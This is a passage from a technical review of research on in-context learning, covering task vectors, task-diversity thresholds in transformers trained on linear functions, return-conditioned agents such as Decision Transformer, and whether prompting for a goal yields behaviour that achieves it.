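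They also found that models gave more weight to recent examples. After equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, a model tended to follow whichever kind came last. Order would not affect the predictions of the ideal predictor in Wakayama and Suzuki's setting. But real documents change subject, so a good predictor of real text might reasonably give recent lines more weight. This finding is therefore weaker evidence against the Bayesian account than the lasting gap in confidence.

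Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, report that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context performance. This suggests that recognition isn't just an early stage that learning later replaces. They also combined two small models adaptively, and the pair outperformed a larger model with more than twice the parameters.

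### Task vectors and function vectors

If prompts select tasks, we might expect to find the selected task represented inside the network. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) argue in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the model often compresses the examples in a prompt into a single vector (a list of numbers describing the network's internal activity) and uses that vector to process the new input.

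To find such a vector, researchers might give the model several pairs of opposites, each joined by an arrow, and record one layer's activity at the last arrow. They then insert this vector while the model reads a new word with no examples before it. If the model produces the opposite of that word, the vector must carry the information the examples supplied. Researchers usually average the activity over many prompts for the same task, according to *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), so the vector reflects the idea of finding an antonym rather than particular pairs of words.

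Todd and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They measured how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) affected the model's answers across many tasks. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the strongest effects, mostly in the early and middle layers. They call the sum of these heads' average outputs on a task the function vector for that task.

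This is good evidence that the prompt's influence often passes through a compact internal signal that researchers can move from one context to another. It also fits the idea that a prompt sets a goal, because the signal can be separate from the input the model works on. But a compact signal could equally describe a rule the model has just learned, such as a new line, which can be specified by two numbers, its slope and intercept.

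Later work supports this caution. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, it need not match a task the model already stores, since a weighted mixture of new examples could carry new information. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if inserting it performs about as well as the full set of examples and better than no examples, which is a stricter test than whether it shifts the output in the right direction.

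The model also doesn't always seem to identify the task in a way that people would recognise. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) gave models prompts such as "Germany" with the label "Berlin", followed by "Japan", and checked whether the label brought up the token "capital". Models showed this sort of recognition on some datasets but not others. For film reviews, the token "sentiment" did not appear very clearly.

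Function vectors may also be less abstract than they first appeared. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the attention heads with the largest effect on the answer, which make up function vectors, with the heads that represent a concept most consistently when the prompt's format changes, for example from an open question to multiple choice. The top 20 heads in each set hardly overlapped. The function-vector heads still affected the answer when activity recorded in one format was inserted into a prompt in another. So these heads matter in both formats, but the activity that drives the answer mostly changes with the format. This may partly explain why two prompts with the same meaning can produce different behaviour in one model.

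### Which models learn, and what this means for goals

The evidence suggests that prompts pick out tasks that small base models already know. These models get most of the benefit of examples even when the labels are random, do badly with arbitrary labels, and mostly ignore flipped ones. Large base models also draw on tasks they already know, which probably explains much of their success on familiar tasks, but they can learn new labels and at least some new distinctions from the prompt too. In these studies, "large" mostly means 60 billion parameters or more, though LLaMa-2 models with 7 and 13 billion also beat guessing on the private messages. Post-trained models are a mixed case, since instruction tuning strengthened both learning from the prompt and prior preferences in PaLM.

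All of these label experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and nearly all of the tasks were classification. Task learning increased with model size, so today's models can probably learn more from a prompt, though this is an extrapolation. Results from classification also may not apply to much longer tasks, such as carrying out a plan with fifty steps.

If a large model can learn from its prompt, the tasks in its training data don't strictly limit its goals. A model that has learned the general form of a goal such as "free the belt more than k times in ten attempts" might handle a new value of k, just as a Bayesian predictor can handle a new line.

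For the world-model theorems, though, examples can cause the same problem as a prompt that states how often the reset works. Suppose a prompt shows the maintenance robot's correct choices for the first five thresholds (red, red, red, green, green) and asks for the sixth. A model can answer "green" by continuing the pattern, without knowing anything about conveyor belts. An outsider could use its answers to estimate that the reset works about 30% of the time, but that information came from whoever wrote the examples. Examples can therefore help a model achieve a wider range of goals without adding evidence about what it learned in pretraining.

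## How far does in-context ability reach beyond the tasks seen in training?

Kossen and colleagues tested models on two people's private messages because they needed a task that could not have been in the training data. Such tasks are hard to find because nobody has a full list of the tasks in a web-scale dataset. When a language model does something unusual from a prompt, outsiders usually can't tell whether it learned the task from the prompt or was trained on something similar. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) treats learning a new task and drawing on a similar trained one as separate abilities, and examines how the first depends on the new task's relation to the training tasks.

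Researchers can get around this problem by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. They choose every training task, so they know whether a test task is new. They can often also calculate the best possible answer and measure how far the network falls short of it. But these tasks are far simpler than most things people ask of a language model.

### Linear functions as tasks

In the standard set-up, each task is a linear function. A training sequence consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a list of numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus some random noise. With eight inputs:

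y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The coefficients w₁ to w₈ define the task. They stay the same throughout a sequence but differ between tasks, and they are never included in the network's input. The network has to predict each y from the current x and the earlier pairs, so it can do well only by inferring the coefficients from those pairs.

In earlier experiments of this kind, researchers drew new coefficients for every sequence, which gave the network an unlimited supply of training tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed number of tasks before training and reused them throughout, always with fresh inputs and noise. They varied the number of tasks up to about a million and tested each network on new tasks from the same continuous family, with up to 16 examples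 per prompt.

They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the task must be one of those in the training set. It weights each training task by how well it fits the examples and averages their coefficients. The generalising predictor assumes only that the coefficients came from the family's bell-shaped distribution, so it can arrive at any values. Its formula is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a linear function to the examples while pulling the coefficients slightly towards zero. (The names come from Wurgaft and colleagues, whose work appears below.)

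A version with one input shows the difference. Suppose the training set contains only two tasks, with slopes 2 and −1, and the new task has a slope of 1. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments, although the examples here happen to contain no noise:

| Examples in the prompt | Slope estimated by the memorising predictor | Slope estimated by the generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.00 |
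| (1, 1) | 1.99 | 0.80 |
| The same, and (2, 2) | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| The same, and (3, 3) | 2.00 | 0.98 |

The memorising predictor converges on the nearest training task, and more examples don't move it any further. If the training set contained a hundred slopes, one of them would probably be close to 1 and the error would be small. But with eight coefficients, even thousands of training tasks leave large gaps between them.

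### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues' main network used GPT-2's design but with only eight layers. When trained on 64 tasks or fewer, it behaved like the memorising predictor, performing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like the generalising predictor. With 32,768, it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks, including those halfway between two training tasks, where the memorising predictor still did poorly.

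Because the change was gradual, Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by giving the networks more training sequences without adding any tasks. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, the extra training made a network specialise in its training tasks, as one would expect. Somewhere between 16,384 (2¹⁴) and 32,768 (2¹⁵) tasks, the effect reversed, and more training on the same tasks brought the network's predictions closer to ridge regression. They call this point the task-diversity threshold.

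This is surprising because the network had plenty of chances to memorise its training tasks. The basic training run used 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 tasks, and memorising the tasks would have given a lower training loss. Instead, the network learned a rule that was slightly worse on those tasks and much better on new ones.

The threshold rose only slowly as the tasks became more complex:

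| Inputs per task | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|
| 8 | 16,000 tasks |
| 16 | 33,000 tasks |
| 32 | 66,000 tasks |

Raventós and colleagues' networks needed only about twice as many training tasks each time the number of inputs doubled. The number of possible tasks grows much faster. If each coefficient could take only two values, there would be 256 possible tasks with 8 inputs and about 4.3 billion with 32. A network that depended on having seen a similar task before would therefore need vastly more training tasks as the number of inputs increased.

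The threshold also depended on the network and how it was trained. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but made the network's predictions less accurate. A smaller network with four layers had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this network deeper or wider raised the threshold, but making the main network wider did not.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks generalised only because they hadn't finished learning their training tasks. Training the smaller network for four times as long did not change the threshold. They also tested whether the networks had memorised the tasks imprecisely. To imitate this, they blurred the memorising predictor's list of tasks, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. With 8,192 or more training tasks, the main network still outperformed the blurred predictor. Both results suggest that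 the network had learned a general method for fitting linear functions.

### What "non-Bayesian" means here

The word "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title refers to the prior set by the training tasks. The memorising predictor gives every new task a prior of zero, which no number of examples can change. Above the threshold, the networks still solved new tasks, so the frequencies of the training tasks can't fully explain their behaviour.

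But ridge regression is also Bayesian, since it is the best possible predictor under a prior that covers the whole family of linear functions. The result therefore shows that networks can behave as though their prior were much wider than their training data strictly supports, not that they ignore Bayes' rule. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold when they drew the coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Above that threshold, the networks again came close to the best predictor for the whole family.

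### Why a network might generalise first and memorise later

The memorising predictor always has the lower training loss, so it isn't obvious why a network would learn the generalising one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that training trades loss against complexity. They trained transformers on linear functions, a classification task and an urn problem, in which the network predicts the next ball from those already drawn. In the urn problem, a memorising predictor infers which of the training urns the balls probably came from, while a generalising predictor just counts the balls of each kind. In all three settings, the networks' behaviour moved between the two types of predictor.

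Their formula for which one wins is

log-odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor. Ridge regression takes a few lines of code however many tasks there are, but the memorising predictor needs a stored copy of every training task.

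Early in training, N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the advantage in loss can overtake the penalty, and the network starts to memorise. With a moderate number of tasks, a network therefore learns to solve new tasks and later loses that ability.

Adding tasks delays the loss of the ability because a longer list of tasks carries a larger penalty and is more like the whole family, which reduces the benefit of memorising it. If α is 0.5 (an invented value), and adding tasks doubles the penalty and halves the advantage in loss from memorising, the network needs 16 times as much training before it switches to memorising.

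With three fitted constants, Wurgaft and colleagues' model predicted the networks' outputs very well throughout training, explaining 97% of the variance for linear functions. This strongly supports the trade-off in these settings, but they chose settings where two predictors account for nearly all of the behaviour. That would not be true of a model trained on a language model's data.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute a claim by Raventós and colleagues that a network above the threshold only gets closer to the generalising predictor as training continues. In their own experiments, networks with 256 or 512 tasks went on generalising for all 100,000 training steps. These networks moved closer to ridge regression, the generalising predictor, but moved towards the memorising predictor faster. Wurgaft and colleagues think that such networks would probably memorise eventually, possibly after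 an extremely long time.

The two groups' measurements are compatible, since a network can approach both predictors at once, and the predictors become more alike as the number of tasks grows. The groups disagree about what would happen with much more training, which neither observed. Wurgaft and colleagues allow that the switch might never happen if there are enough tasks for the two predictors' outputs to be nearly identical.

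In-context learning can also fade without giving way to pure memorisation. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) used a task that a network could solve either from the examples in its prompt or from information stored in its weights. The network ended up using a mixture of the two. In-context learning and this mixed strategy also helped each other develop, which may be why in-context learning appeared at all.

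These results are hard to apply to large language models. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, which suggests that a very large model needs more varied training data to generalise, but web text is also much more varied than a list of linear functions. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide such text into tasks and count them, so we can't tell which side of a threshold a language model is on.

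### How much of the task space does training need to cover?

Raventós and colleagues drew their training tasks from the whole family, so the new tasks always fell among the ones seen in training. A harder test leaves an entire region of the family out of training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with linear functions of ten inputs.

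Goddard and colleagues treated each task's coefficients as a vector of length one, so that similar tasks point in similar directions. All the training tasks lay within a certain angle of one central vector. A limit of 15° kept the tasks much alike, and a limit of 180° allowed every direction. They then tested the networks on tasks at every angle from the centre, including some that pointed almost the opposite way.

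Networks trained on angles below about 120° did well within the training region and worse outside it. Those trained on angles of about 120° or more did well everywhere. This threshold rose to about 135° with noisy examples and did not depend on the number of layers.

In ten dimensions, an angle of 120° covers about 94% of all directions, even though it is only two-thirds of the full 180°. That left only about 6% of the tasks to generalise to, which makes the result less impressive. However, the change came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where 120° covers 75% of directions, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of tasks covered. There were also signs of generalisation at much smaller angles. Networks trained on an angle of 45°, less than 1% of directions in ten dimensions, already did better on nearly opposite tasks than a predictor that picks the closest training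 task.

This fits the result of Zhu and colleagues described earlier, in which a transformer seemed to extrapolate to coefficients outside its training range. Within that range, its predictions nearly matched those of an ideal Bayesian method that had to infer the prior from the same prompt.

How well a network handles new tasks depends on both the number of training tasks and how widely they are spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, varying the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048 and the angle spanned by the region the tasks came from. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on all new ones. Those trained on many similar tasks could solve new tasks inside the training region but not outside it. Only networks trained on many tasks spread over a wide region could solve new tasks everywhere.

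Specialising also has a benefit when a prompt contains only a few examples. In that case, the networks trained on a narrow region were more accurate within it than ordinary least squares, a standard method that makes no assumptions about which coefficients are likely. Training had already biased the networks towards coefficients from that region, so they needed fewer examples to make good predictions.

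Goddard and colleagues found similar changes in a classification task and in small nonlinear functions, at angles between about 60° and 135°. But they discuss a failure reported by Hill, Eyre and Creager, whose networks could not handle tasks at right angles to all of their training tasks. If every training function uses only the first five of ten inputs, a network can reach a perfect training score while ignoring the other five. That network will fail on a function that depends only on the other five, no matter how many functions of the first five it was trained on.

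### Other families of function

The new tasks so far were all linear, like the training tasks. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested a different kind of function in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*.

They first trained transformers on mixtures of two families of functions. In one mixture, half of the functions depended on all 20 inputs and half on only two. Sixteen examples are too few to determine 20 coefficients but can be enough to find two, so the best method depends on which family the function comes from. The network performed about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone. It had learned to identify the family from the examples. A network trained only on functions of two inputs did badly on functions of all 20.

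They then trained a network on straight lines and waves (cosine functions) and tested it on weighted sums of the two. When the sum was mostly a line or mostly a wave, the network's predictions were reasonable. When both parts contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and did not follow the examples, although it could handle either part alone.

The network also failed on waves with extreme frequencies, even though it had trained on waves. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled fairly rare frequencies, but its predictions failed as the frequencies became more extreme. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any general ability to learn.

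Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, reached a similar conclusion with a GPT-2 model. When they gave it examples of an unfamiliar function, it behaved as if it were choosing a function from its training families and adjusting it to fit. Similarly, one of Yadlowsky and colleagues' networks, trained only on straight lines, predicted roughly the best-fitting straight line when the examples came from a line plus a wave.

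Wang and colleagues also looked at the ability to learn arbitrary labels, which Pan and colleagues used to measure task learning in language models. They found this ability only when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. They therefore think that learning to use "foo" and "bar" as labels may not show that a model can learn a new task.

These results don't transfer directly to language models, because all of these networks take numbers rather than tokens as input. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version that takes tokens, but could not get its loss to fall much.

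### From new functions to new goals

Raventós and colleagues' networks learned from a finite set of tasks to solve an unlimited number of new ones. This makes it more plausible that a model could handle new values of k in the maintenance robot's goals, as suggested earlier. It also bears on the objection, discussed in a later section, that prompts express only a finite number of goals.

It is less clear that a model could handle new combinations of goals. Richens and colleagues' theorem covers complex goals built from simple ones with "then" and "or". Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a network that learned to fit both lines and waves but could not fit their sum. The comparison is loose, because doing one thing after another is different from adding two functions, and because web text contains many compound requests, whereas the network's training data contained no sums. But we can't assume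 that a model competent at two goals separately will be competent at their combination.

Tasks orthogonal to the training tasks are like goals that depend on a part of the environment that never mattered in training. The outsider in Theorem 1 learns nothing about the fuse from goals about the reset button, and a model trained only on those goals need not learn anything about the fuse either.

The experiments also measure success differently from the theorem. Raventós and colleagues report average error over new tasks, so their results match Nayebi's average-case version more closely than they match Theorem 1.

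The networks get the coefficients from the prompt, but they learn roughly how noisy the data are from training. They need this to match ridge regression closely, because its formula contains the noise variance, which was the same in every task and not stated in any prompt. It makes sense that facts shared by all the training tasks would end up in the weights, while facts that vary between tasks have to come from the prompt. A model could therefore learn from training how often a reset button works if every training record involved the same machine, but not if each involved a different one.

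These networks learned each task from examples, and the experiments did not test prompts that state the goal in words, as people's prompts usually do. A model that can find a new slope from five examples may not be able to find it from a sentence. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* suggests studying how well in-context learning carries over between different ways of presenting information.

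### Tasks that take several steps

In all the experiments with functions, a bad prediction doesn't affect what the network sees next. Whatever it predicts, the sequence continues with the correct y and then a new x. But an agent that makes a bad move has to continue from wherever the move leaves it, which may be a situation unlike anything in training.

Researchers study this harder case through in-context reinforcement learning. They train a network on records of agents acting in many environments, then let it act in a new environment with its weights fixed. The prompt contains either the network's own actions and their results so far or a demonstration by another agent.

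*Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023) varied the number of training tasks in this setting and tested networks on five unseen tasks from MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon-exploration games. As the number of training tasks rose from one to eight, the average score improved both with and without a demonstration in the prompt. Beyond eight, it levelled off. With four training tasks, the networks could learn only some of the new tasks from a demonstration. The paper suggests that the benefit of extra training tasks may depend on how similar they are to the test tasks.

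The general pattern is the same as with linear functions, but the numbers of tasks are much smaller. Raventós and colleagues' main network still behaved like the memorising predictor at 64 tasks and crossed the threshold only after 16,000. A plateau at eight games is therefore weak evidence of a real limit. The extra games may have been too similar to add anything, or the experiment may have stopped far short of the number needed.

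*Vintix* (2025) used a larger set of 87 tasks, including tasks for robot arms and for pairs of robot hands. Its network improved by trial and error on some unseen tasks but could not yet handle substantially new ones. It did no better than random actions at picking objects from a bin, and worse at a task with a kettle. The paper notes that earlier researchers had used far more tasks even in toy environments. Collecting that many robot tasks is difficult in practice because each one needs its own simulation and records of an agent performing it, whereas a program can generate a million linear functions almost instantly.

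*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) generates its tasks automatically in an environment called Banyan, which lets researchers separately vary the layout, the task's structure and the specific version of that structure. More varied training helped agents on other sets of tasks. But when agents continued training on a series of new sets, a little variety helped them learn each one, while a lot hindered them. A prompted base model doesn't update its weights, so this drawback may not apply to it. The improved transfer is more relevant, though the agents were trained with rewards rather than on next-token prediction.

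## Does asking for a goal produce behaviour that achieves it?

A base model that had learned its training text perfectly would copy people's blunders along with their good moves. After a stated goal, it would choose each action with probability

p(action | history, goal text)

This is how often people who wrote that goal, after that history, went on to take the action. To succeed as often as possible, an agent should instead take the action with the highest value of

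P(goal achieved | history, action, best possible play afterwards)

Under the theorems, the agent can fall short of this by the failure rate δ. The two quantities favour the same action only where people are good at what they write about.

### Two buttons

Suppose a player can press one of two buttons once. The safe button wins with probability 0.9 and the risky one with probability 0.5. Authors who write that they want to win press the safe button only 40% of the time. (The numbers are invented. If the text stated both odds, people would presumably choose better, so 40% is more plausible where they misjudge them.)

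| How the model chooses | Presses safe | Wins | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples after a prompt stating the goal | 40% | 66% | 0.27 |
| Takes the likeliest action after that prompt | 0% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Samples after a prompt that also records a win | 55% | 72% | 0.20 |
| Takes the likeliest action after a recorded win | 100% | 90% | 0 |

Recording a win helps because winners pressed the safe button more often than other players. Safe wins make up 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of all games and risky wins 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so 36/66 of the winners, or 55%, pressed safe. But a small change would undo the perfect result in the last row. If players pressed the safe button 35% of the time instead of 40%, most winners would have pressed the risky one, and δ would be 0.44 again.

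All four rows use the same weights, but they are different policies because the prompt or the decoding rule (the rule for turning probabilities into a choice) differs. A world-model theorem applies to a policy. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues covers deterministic agents, so it could apply only to the rows that take the most likely action. For the sampling rows, we would need Cifuentes's version, which requires δ below one half.

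That limit is harder to meet for long goals. If the player has to win three such games in a row, the sampling model in the first row succeeds 29% of the time and the best possible agent 73%, so δ rises from 0.27 to 0.61. Sampling after a recorded win keeps δ just below one half for three games but not for four. The theorems give useful estimates only for deep goals, so small departures from the best action matter a lot.

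The decoding rule also matters for a newer theorem. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent that achieves deep enough tasks encodes a partial world model, limited to actions that reliably have their intended results. They let the agent miss the standard on some share of the tasks, but they still compare it with the best possible policy and assume that the agent is deterministic.

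### Asking for an outcome

The closest studies of prompts that record a success are outside language. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on records of agents in Atari games and other control tasks. Before each action, the record gives the total reward still to come in that episode, which *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) calls "returns-to-go". A person then enters a high target for this total, and the model predicts the actions that go with it. This matched or beat the leading methods of the time that learn from fixed records without a model of the environment.

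Ordinary text sometimes has the same structure. A chess record can list the result above the moves, so a prompt can specify a win for White before White's first move.

Asking for better performance than the training data contain can make performance worse. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance rose with the requested return up to about the highest return in the data, then fell sharply. Prompting a language model with a chess game header that lists a rating of 2900 might carry a similar risk.

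Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model does with unlimited data:

π(action | state, return) = β(action | state) × P(return | state, action) / P(return | state)

Here β is the policy of whoever produced the records. The formula takes that policy and gives more weight to actions that often preceded the requested return, as in the third row of the table. They prove that the model comes close to the return requested under three conditions:

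- Coverage: from every starting state, the requested return occurs in the records with probability at least α.
- Near determinism: each action has its usual reward and next state, except with probability at most ε.
- Consistency: after each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received.

The average shortfall is then at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where H is the number of steps and each step's reward is at most 1. With 10 steps and α = 0.1, an ε of 0.001 limits the shortfall to 1.2 out of a possible 10. An ε of 0.01 gives a limit of 12, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10. If ε is zero, α is above zero and the user requests exactly the best achievable return, the model behaves optimally.

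Asking for a goal can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, and the training records contain both equally often. If the user asks for a reward of 1, the model gambles, because every matching record took the gamble, and its average reward is 0.01. Asking for 0.99 would fix this, but the user would have to know the right number.

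In another case, no request works. The good action wins with probability 0.99 but makes up only 1% of the records, while the bad action wins with probability 0.01 and makes up the other 99%. Each action therefore accounts for half of the recorded wins. A model that samples its action conditional on a win picks the good action half the time, which gives δ of about 0.49. If the good action were slightly rarer, a model that chose the most likely action given a win would pick the bad one, and δ would be 0.99.

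Even without any randomness, the amount of data needed can be enormous. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, each correct step gives a reward of 1 on the better path and 0.5 on the worse path, but the recorded agent is much less likely to take the correct steps on the better path. A total return of 3 is therefore about 16 times as likely on the worse path. Only returns above half the number of steps indicate the better path, and with 20 steps, at most one record in ten billion has such a return.

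The method also can't, in general, join a good first half from one record to a good second half from another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists this as the method's central limitation. Dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow, can join them.

A base model may do better than these results suggest, because its training text includes explanations of why one choice beats another as well as records of what people chose.

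### Luck mistaken for skill

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions that are equally common in the records. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average, but one pays 1 half the time. Of the records with a reward of exactly 1, two-thirds took the sure payment and a third took that gamble. A model that imitates those records therefore gambles a third of the time. The gamble's average return is −2.5, so the model averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17, although it could have had 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the matching records exclude every time the gamble failed.

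They also prove that, if a model has learned the records perfectly and an outcome sometimes occurs in them, asking for that outcome produces it every time if and only if knowing the outcome would not change the probability of any next state, given the history and actions so far. Winning fails this test in the two-button game, because the safe button wins 90% of the time overall but 100% of the time among recorded wins.

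Chess probably doesn't meet this condition either. The rules involve no chance, but the opponent's replies are uncertain, and games whose header records a win for White are more likely to contain mistakes by Black. A model given that header might therefore play a trap that works only if Black replies carelessly.

Paster and colleagues' solution, ESPER, groups the records so that luck doesn't affect which group a record belongs to, then labels each record with its group's average return. In the two-button game, the records could form one group for each button, labelled 0.9 and 0.5. Asking for 0.9 would then always select the safe button. With 1 as the best possible average score, the results were:

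| Task | Decision Transformer | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

ESPER relabels the data and trains a new model, so it is more than a better prompt.

### Good plans that people usually botch

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a problem that arises when there are only a few good records and many bad ones. A predictor can correctly treat an action as evidence of a bad outcome even though the best policy would take that action.

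For example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chess player can sacrifice a piece or play a quiet move. The sacrifice wins 95% of the time with the right follow-up and never without it, but only 10% of players find the follow-up. The quiet move wins 60% of the time. Players who sacrifice therefore win 9.5% of their games. If both moves are equally common, 86% of the winners played the quiet move.

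Taking the most likely action after a recorded win now gives the quiet move, with δ of about 0.37. The model could have followed up the sacrifice correctly, because every winner who sacrificed did so. But its prediction for the first move depends on how players usually continue after a sacrifice, and most continue badly. This method, which was perfect for a single press, can therefore fail on a two-step plan.

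### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A model that acts adds its own choices to the text it conditions on. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead the model. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and the training records come from an expert who knows which is which. The records leave out what the expert knows, so they show only the expert opening a box and finding the prize.

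The model picks each box with probability one half, which is reasonable. But once it has picked one, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the chosen box always had the prize in the records. The true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this mistaken certainty a delusion. The model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was, even though it chose at random.

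Their second example lets the error build up. A machine has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and gets nothing:

| | Odds that lever 3, rather than a given other lever, is best |
|---|---|
| Effect of the choice | multiplied by 6 (0.6/0.1) |
| Effect of the failure | divided by 3 (0.25/0.75) |
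| Both together | doubled |

The probability that lever 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%, but the model raises it to 33%. In one of Ortega and colleagues' sample runs, the model pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although lever 1 was best. Another run settled on a wrong lever. When Ortega and colleagues counted the payouts as evidence but not the model's choices, the model ended up mostly pulling the best lever in all three runs.

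They extend the argument to goals. When a user writes a desired outcome into the prompt, the model treats that text as evidence about hidden facts, even though the user chose it.

The problem disappears if the expert had no hidden knowledge, and it is small if the observations soon reveal what the expert knew, so it is most serious when the prompt leaves out something that the people in the training text could see. To correct it, Ortega and colleagues propose training the model on its own runs, with an expert showing at each point what the expert would have done. This changes the model and requires an expert who knows the hidden facts. They describe learning the same thing from fixed records as an open problem.

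Recent language models show a related effect, in which mistakes in the conversation history lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that prompting models to check their own work did not fully fix this, but that showing them only their most recent turns helped a lot. That works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect appeared in Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, regardless of size, but not when they used thinking mode to reason before answering.

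The outsider in the proof of Theorem 1 uses only the agent's first action, which the agent chooses before its own actions can mislead it. But the theorem still assumes that the agent would go on to succeed, and delusions make that less likely.

### Asking for an expert

Describing a skilled author in the prompt can work much better than describing a successful result, because skill doesn't depend on how one game turned out. Suppose a fifth of the authors in the two-button game are experts who press safe 95% of the time. The others press it about 26% of the time, so the overall figure is still 40%. A model that samples after a prompt signalling an expert wins 88% of the time, and δ is only 0.02.

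Prompting a model to perform like an expert works only if its training data includes text by experts and the prompt looks like something that mainly experts write. If many amateurs in the data also introduce themselves as experts, a prompt that uses such an introduction will have less effect.

A long run of wins is harder to achieve by luck than a single win. If 40% of players always press safe and the rest always press risky, more than 99% of those who win ten games in a row are safe players. A high chess rating also reflects many games, so it is better evidence of skill than one announced win. Prompts that specify a win, a winning streak or a high rating all leave the weights unchanged, so using them is still prompt conditioning.

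### Combining many authors

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model trained on people's games can play no better than the best of them if it samples from its predicted probabilities, it has learned the data perfectly, and each player is equally likely to have supplied any given example. Such a model averages the players, and an average can't beat the best of them. The paper leaves open whether sampling could do better when people write mostly about what they know.

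Lowering the temperature can remove the limit. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens, and near zero the model nearly always picks the most likely one. Suppose one chess player always finds the best of ten moves in openings and another does so in endgames, while each picks at random in the other phase. Each finds the best move 55% of the time overall. A model that samples from the average of their move probabilities also finds it 55% of the time. But the best move is by far the most likely in every position, so at a temperature near zero the model nearly always plays it.

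Zhang and colleagues tested this by training 50-million-parameter transformers on human chess games from Lichess, with players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. They did not show the models the ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

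The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions, as expected if players usually make reasonable moves but occasionally blunder. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Lower temperatures also improved reading comprehension in several pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

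Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its data were less varied. Stronger players agreed more on their moves in the positions common enough to compare. As the two-button game shows, the most likely action is often right when authors make different mistakes, but when most of them make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up using simulated experts, also found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model outperform its sources. Zhang and colleagues stress that their earlier chess result shows the removal of errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

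The model trained on players rated up to 1000 also falls well short of the standard in the theorems. It could be expected to lose more games than it won against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. A perfect player would win nearly all of those games, so the model's δ was probably above one half.

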